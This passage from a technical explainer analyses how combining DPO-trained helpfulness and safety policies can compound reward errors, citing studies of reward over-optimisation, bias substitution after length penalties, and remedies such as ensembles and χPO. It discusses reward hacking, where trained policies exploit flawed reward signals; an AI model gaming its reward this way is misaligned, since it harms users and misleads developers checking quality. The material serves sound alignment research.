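### Three ways that combination makes errors worse

Policies trained from the same base model or on the same responses may share errors. If two scores each have an error of typical size s, their sum at λ = 1 has an error of about 1.4s when the errors are independent and 2s when they are identical. Averaging the two scores instead gives an error of about 0.7s when the errors are independent and s when they are identical. In the running example, if the helpfulness and safety policies both overrate A by 1, the combined policy produces A with probability 0.787, the same as when one policy overrates it by 2.

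Length is a plausible source of shared error. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that length explained more of the variation in implicit rewards for weaker models, and for models that stayed closer to the reference. Two small policies trained for different goals could therefore both favour long answers. This is an inference, because the experiments covered one objective at a time.

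Responses that compromise between conflicting objectives are another weak point. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 4, and a third scores 3 on both. The reference model gives the first two with probability 0.495 each and the compromise with probability 0.01. At β = 0.5, each single-objective policy gives the compromise only 0.3% of the time, but a new policy optimised for the sum of the two rewards gives it 36% of the time. Samples from the three existing models would therefore contain few examples of a response that the new policy gives often. If either single-objective policy's implicit reward for the compromise is one point too high, the new policy gives it 80% of the time, and if it is one point too low, 7%.

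Labels for a single objective may provide little information about such compromises. Safety judges may mostly have compared refusals with dangerous answers, and helpfulness judges may have compared complete answers with poor ones. Pooling the labels does not solve this, because DPO's loss does not determine the probability of responses missing from the data. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training a small network on a single preference in an artificial decision tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

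A third danger is optimising repeatedly against the same scores. If the developer makes each trained policy the reference for the next round, the KL penalty starts again from zero. Ideally, n rounds at strength β produce the same policy as one round at β/n. In the example with an error of 1 on A, the probability of A is 58% after one round, 72% after three and 82% after five. With correct scores, it would be 33%, 11% and 3%. Each round may seem to change the policy only slightly, because the developer measures the KL divergence only from the latest reference.

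### Evidence of over-optimisation

Researchers first measured this problem with explicit reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. Optimising too hard against a trained model could lower the score from the first model.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weaker KL constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after only a quarter of the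 data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

They fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − c log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and c are fitted constants. According to this formula, quality peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula.

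For DPO, the accuracy of a checkpoint's implicit reward had little or no correlation with the quality of its summaries, so using ranking accuracy to choose checkpoints as component policies does not guard against over-optimisation. Correcting for length also did not remove the decline in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and may have made it worse.

The experiments tested single policies, but the same risk applies when a developer combines them. Each component's quality may already have peaked and begun to fall, and PECAN's last step optimises a new policy on labels drawn from the components' scores. A developer can roughly compare safety checkpoints using the estimate of d_KL(π_ref ‖ π_g) that PECAN needs for the margin. In the summarisation experiments, quality also rose and then fell as an estimate of this reversed KL divergence grew. The best value would differ between datasets, so a developer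 would still need independent judgements to find it.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If a reward favours long answers, a natural correction is to subtract a penalty for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that this can make another flaw worse. Its main experiment used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an explicit reward model. The length penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

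| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

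A simple model in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose length and hedging, measured in standard deviations, are normally distributed among the reference model's responses and have correlation ρ. If the reward gives weight a to length, removing that weight changes average hedging by −ρa/β, even though the correction applies only to length. With ρ = 0.3 and a = β = 0.1, hedging falls by 0.3 standard deviations. A smaller β makes the side effect larger.

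The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably detect this, even if the tester knows the true reward. The proof uses four reference models with the same test set, rewards and correction. The correction improves the policy with the first two models, but with the second it also shifts another bias. With the third, it makes the policy worse by shifting that bias, and with the fourth, it makes the policy worse without shifting it. Every test-set score is the same in all four cases. A developer can tell the cases apart by sampling from the policy before and after the correction and measuring the samples' true quality and other biases. None of the 30 published studies of bias correction that the paper reviewed reported all the evidence needed.

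The argument extends to DPO because every DPO policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. A developer can subtract a length penalty from the log-ratio, or change DPO's loss or data and retrain. The proof about test sets covers the first approach for scores, such as ranking accuracy, that are unaffected by reward shifts that depend only on the prompt. Comparing samples works for both approaches. The mathematics for the first approach requires the ratio between the policy and reference probabilities to stay within fixed limits, a condition that fails if training drives the probability of some responses towards zero. The experiments used explicit reward models, so they do not show how often the problem occurs with DPO.

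Developers who correct a component policy before combining it should also check the correction within each prompt, because only differences within a prompt affect the combined policy. Measuring across all responses can be misleading. In a test of a published length correction on five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. Within individual prompts, however, four of the models ended with a negative correlation, which in three of them was stronger than the original correlation.

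### Which remedies have good support

The best-supported check is to sample responses from the combined policy and have people or an independent model judge them. This measures errors on the responses the policy gives, which avoids the large factor in the stability theorem. In the first example with an error of 2, the surrogate predicts that safety judges will prefer the new policy's response to the reference model's 52% of the time. The true figure is 40%, and 400 comparisons would be enough to detect the difference. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in such samples, and using a judge that does not share the reward's specification.

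Fresh responses can also improve training, but they need new judgements. Relabelling them with the same implicit reward repeats its mistakes. In Lin and colleagues' iterative experiment, described earlier, an implicit reward produced much smaller gains than an explicit reward model.

An explicit reward model is a useful check on implicit rewards if it comes from a different base model and different data. The evidence is indirect. Explicit models are more robust to changed wording, and MoCAN outperformed PECAN. But an explicit model can still be wrong, and choosing the best of many policies by its score is another form of optimisation. It is therefore better to reserve one scorer for the final check and not use it in training or selection.

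Ensembles combine several scorers trained separately for the same objective. If their errors each have size s and a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the error to 0.77s, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.71s. Rafailov and colleagues cite work on ensembles of explicit reward models, which, according to the title of one cited paper, "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Fisch and colleagues' earlier results also support using ensembles when the members have different length biases. Ensembles of implicit rewards require many models, because five scorers for each of two objectives mean ten DPO policies.

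Requiring a larger safety margin than necessary helps when errors are small. With an error of 1 on A, requiring a surrogate improvement of 0.013 is enough to make the policy truly as safe as the reference model. With an error of 2, true safety still falls by 0.477 when the required improvement is 0.097. The published bound is too loose to use for setting the extra margin. For the smaller error it gives a margin of about 1.0, but even a policy that always refuses improves surrogate safety by only 0.75.

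*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind PECAN) takes a more targeted form of caution by adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Its method, χPO, replaces each log-ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, and caps the resulting gaps. Under the KL penalty alone, an optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. The added penalty lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. In the example with the overrated rare response D, the combined optimum at β = 0.1 then gives D 1.3% of the time instead of 99.9%.

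χPO also has a stronger guarantee than DPO. With enough comparisons, it does nearly as well as any policy that the reference model's responses cover well. The data that DPO needs can depend on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference model and a network able to represent the optimum. Its error bound also grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and there is no clear way to find the ideal β from the data. A simpler method adds a term to DPO's loss that rewards high probability for the reference model's responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that this does not give the same protection without a convexity assumption that language models do not satisfy.

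If the component policies are trained with χPO, multiplying them no longer adds their rewards, because the implicit reward becomes β times the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. The developer has to add the implicit rewards and then solve for the combined probabilities. Huang and colleagues show that searching for λ before training also works with other penalties, although the formula for the dual function changes.
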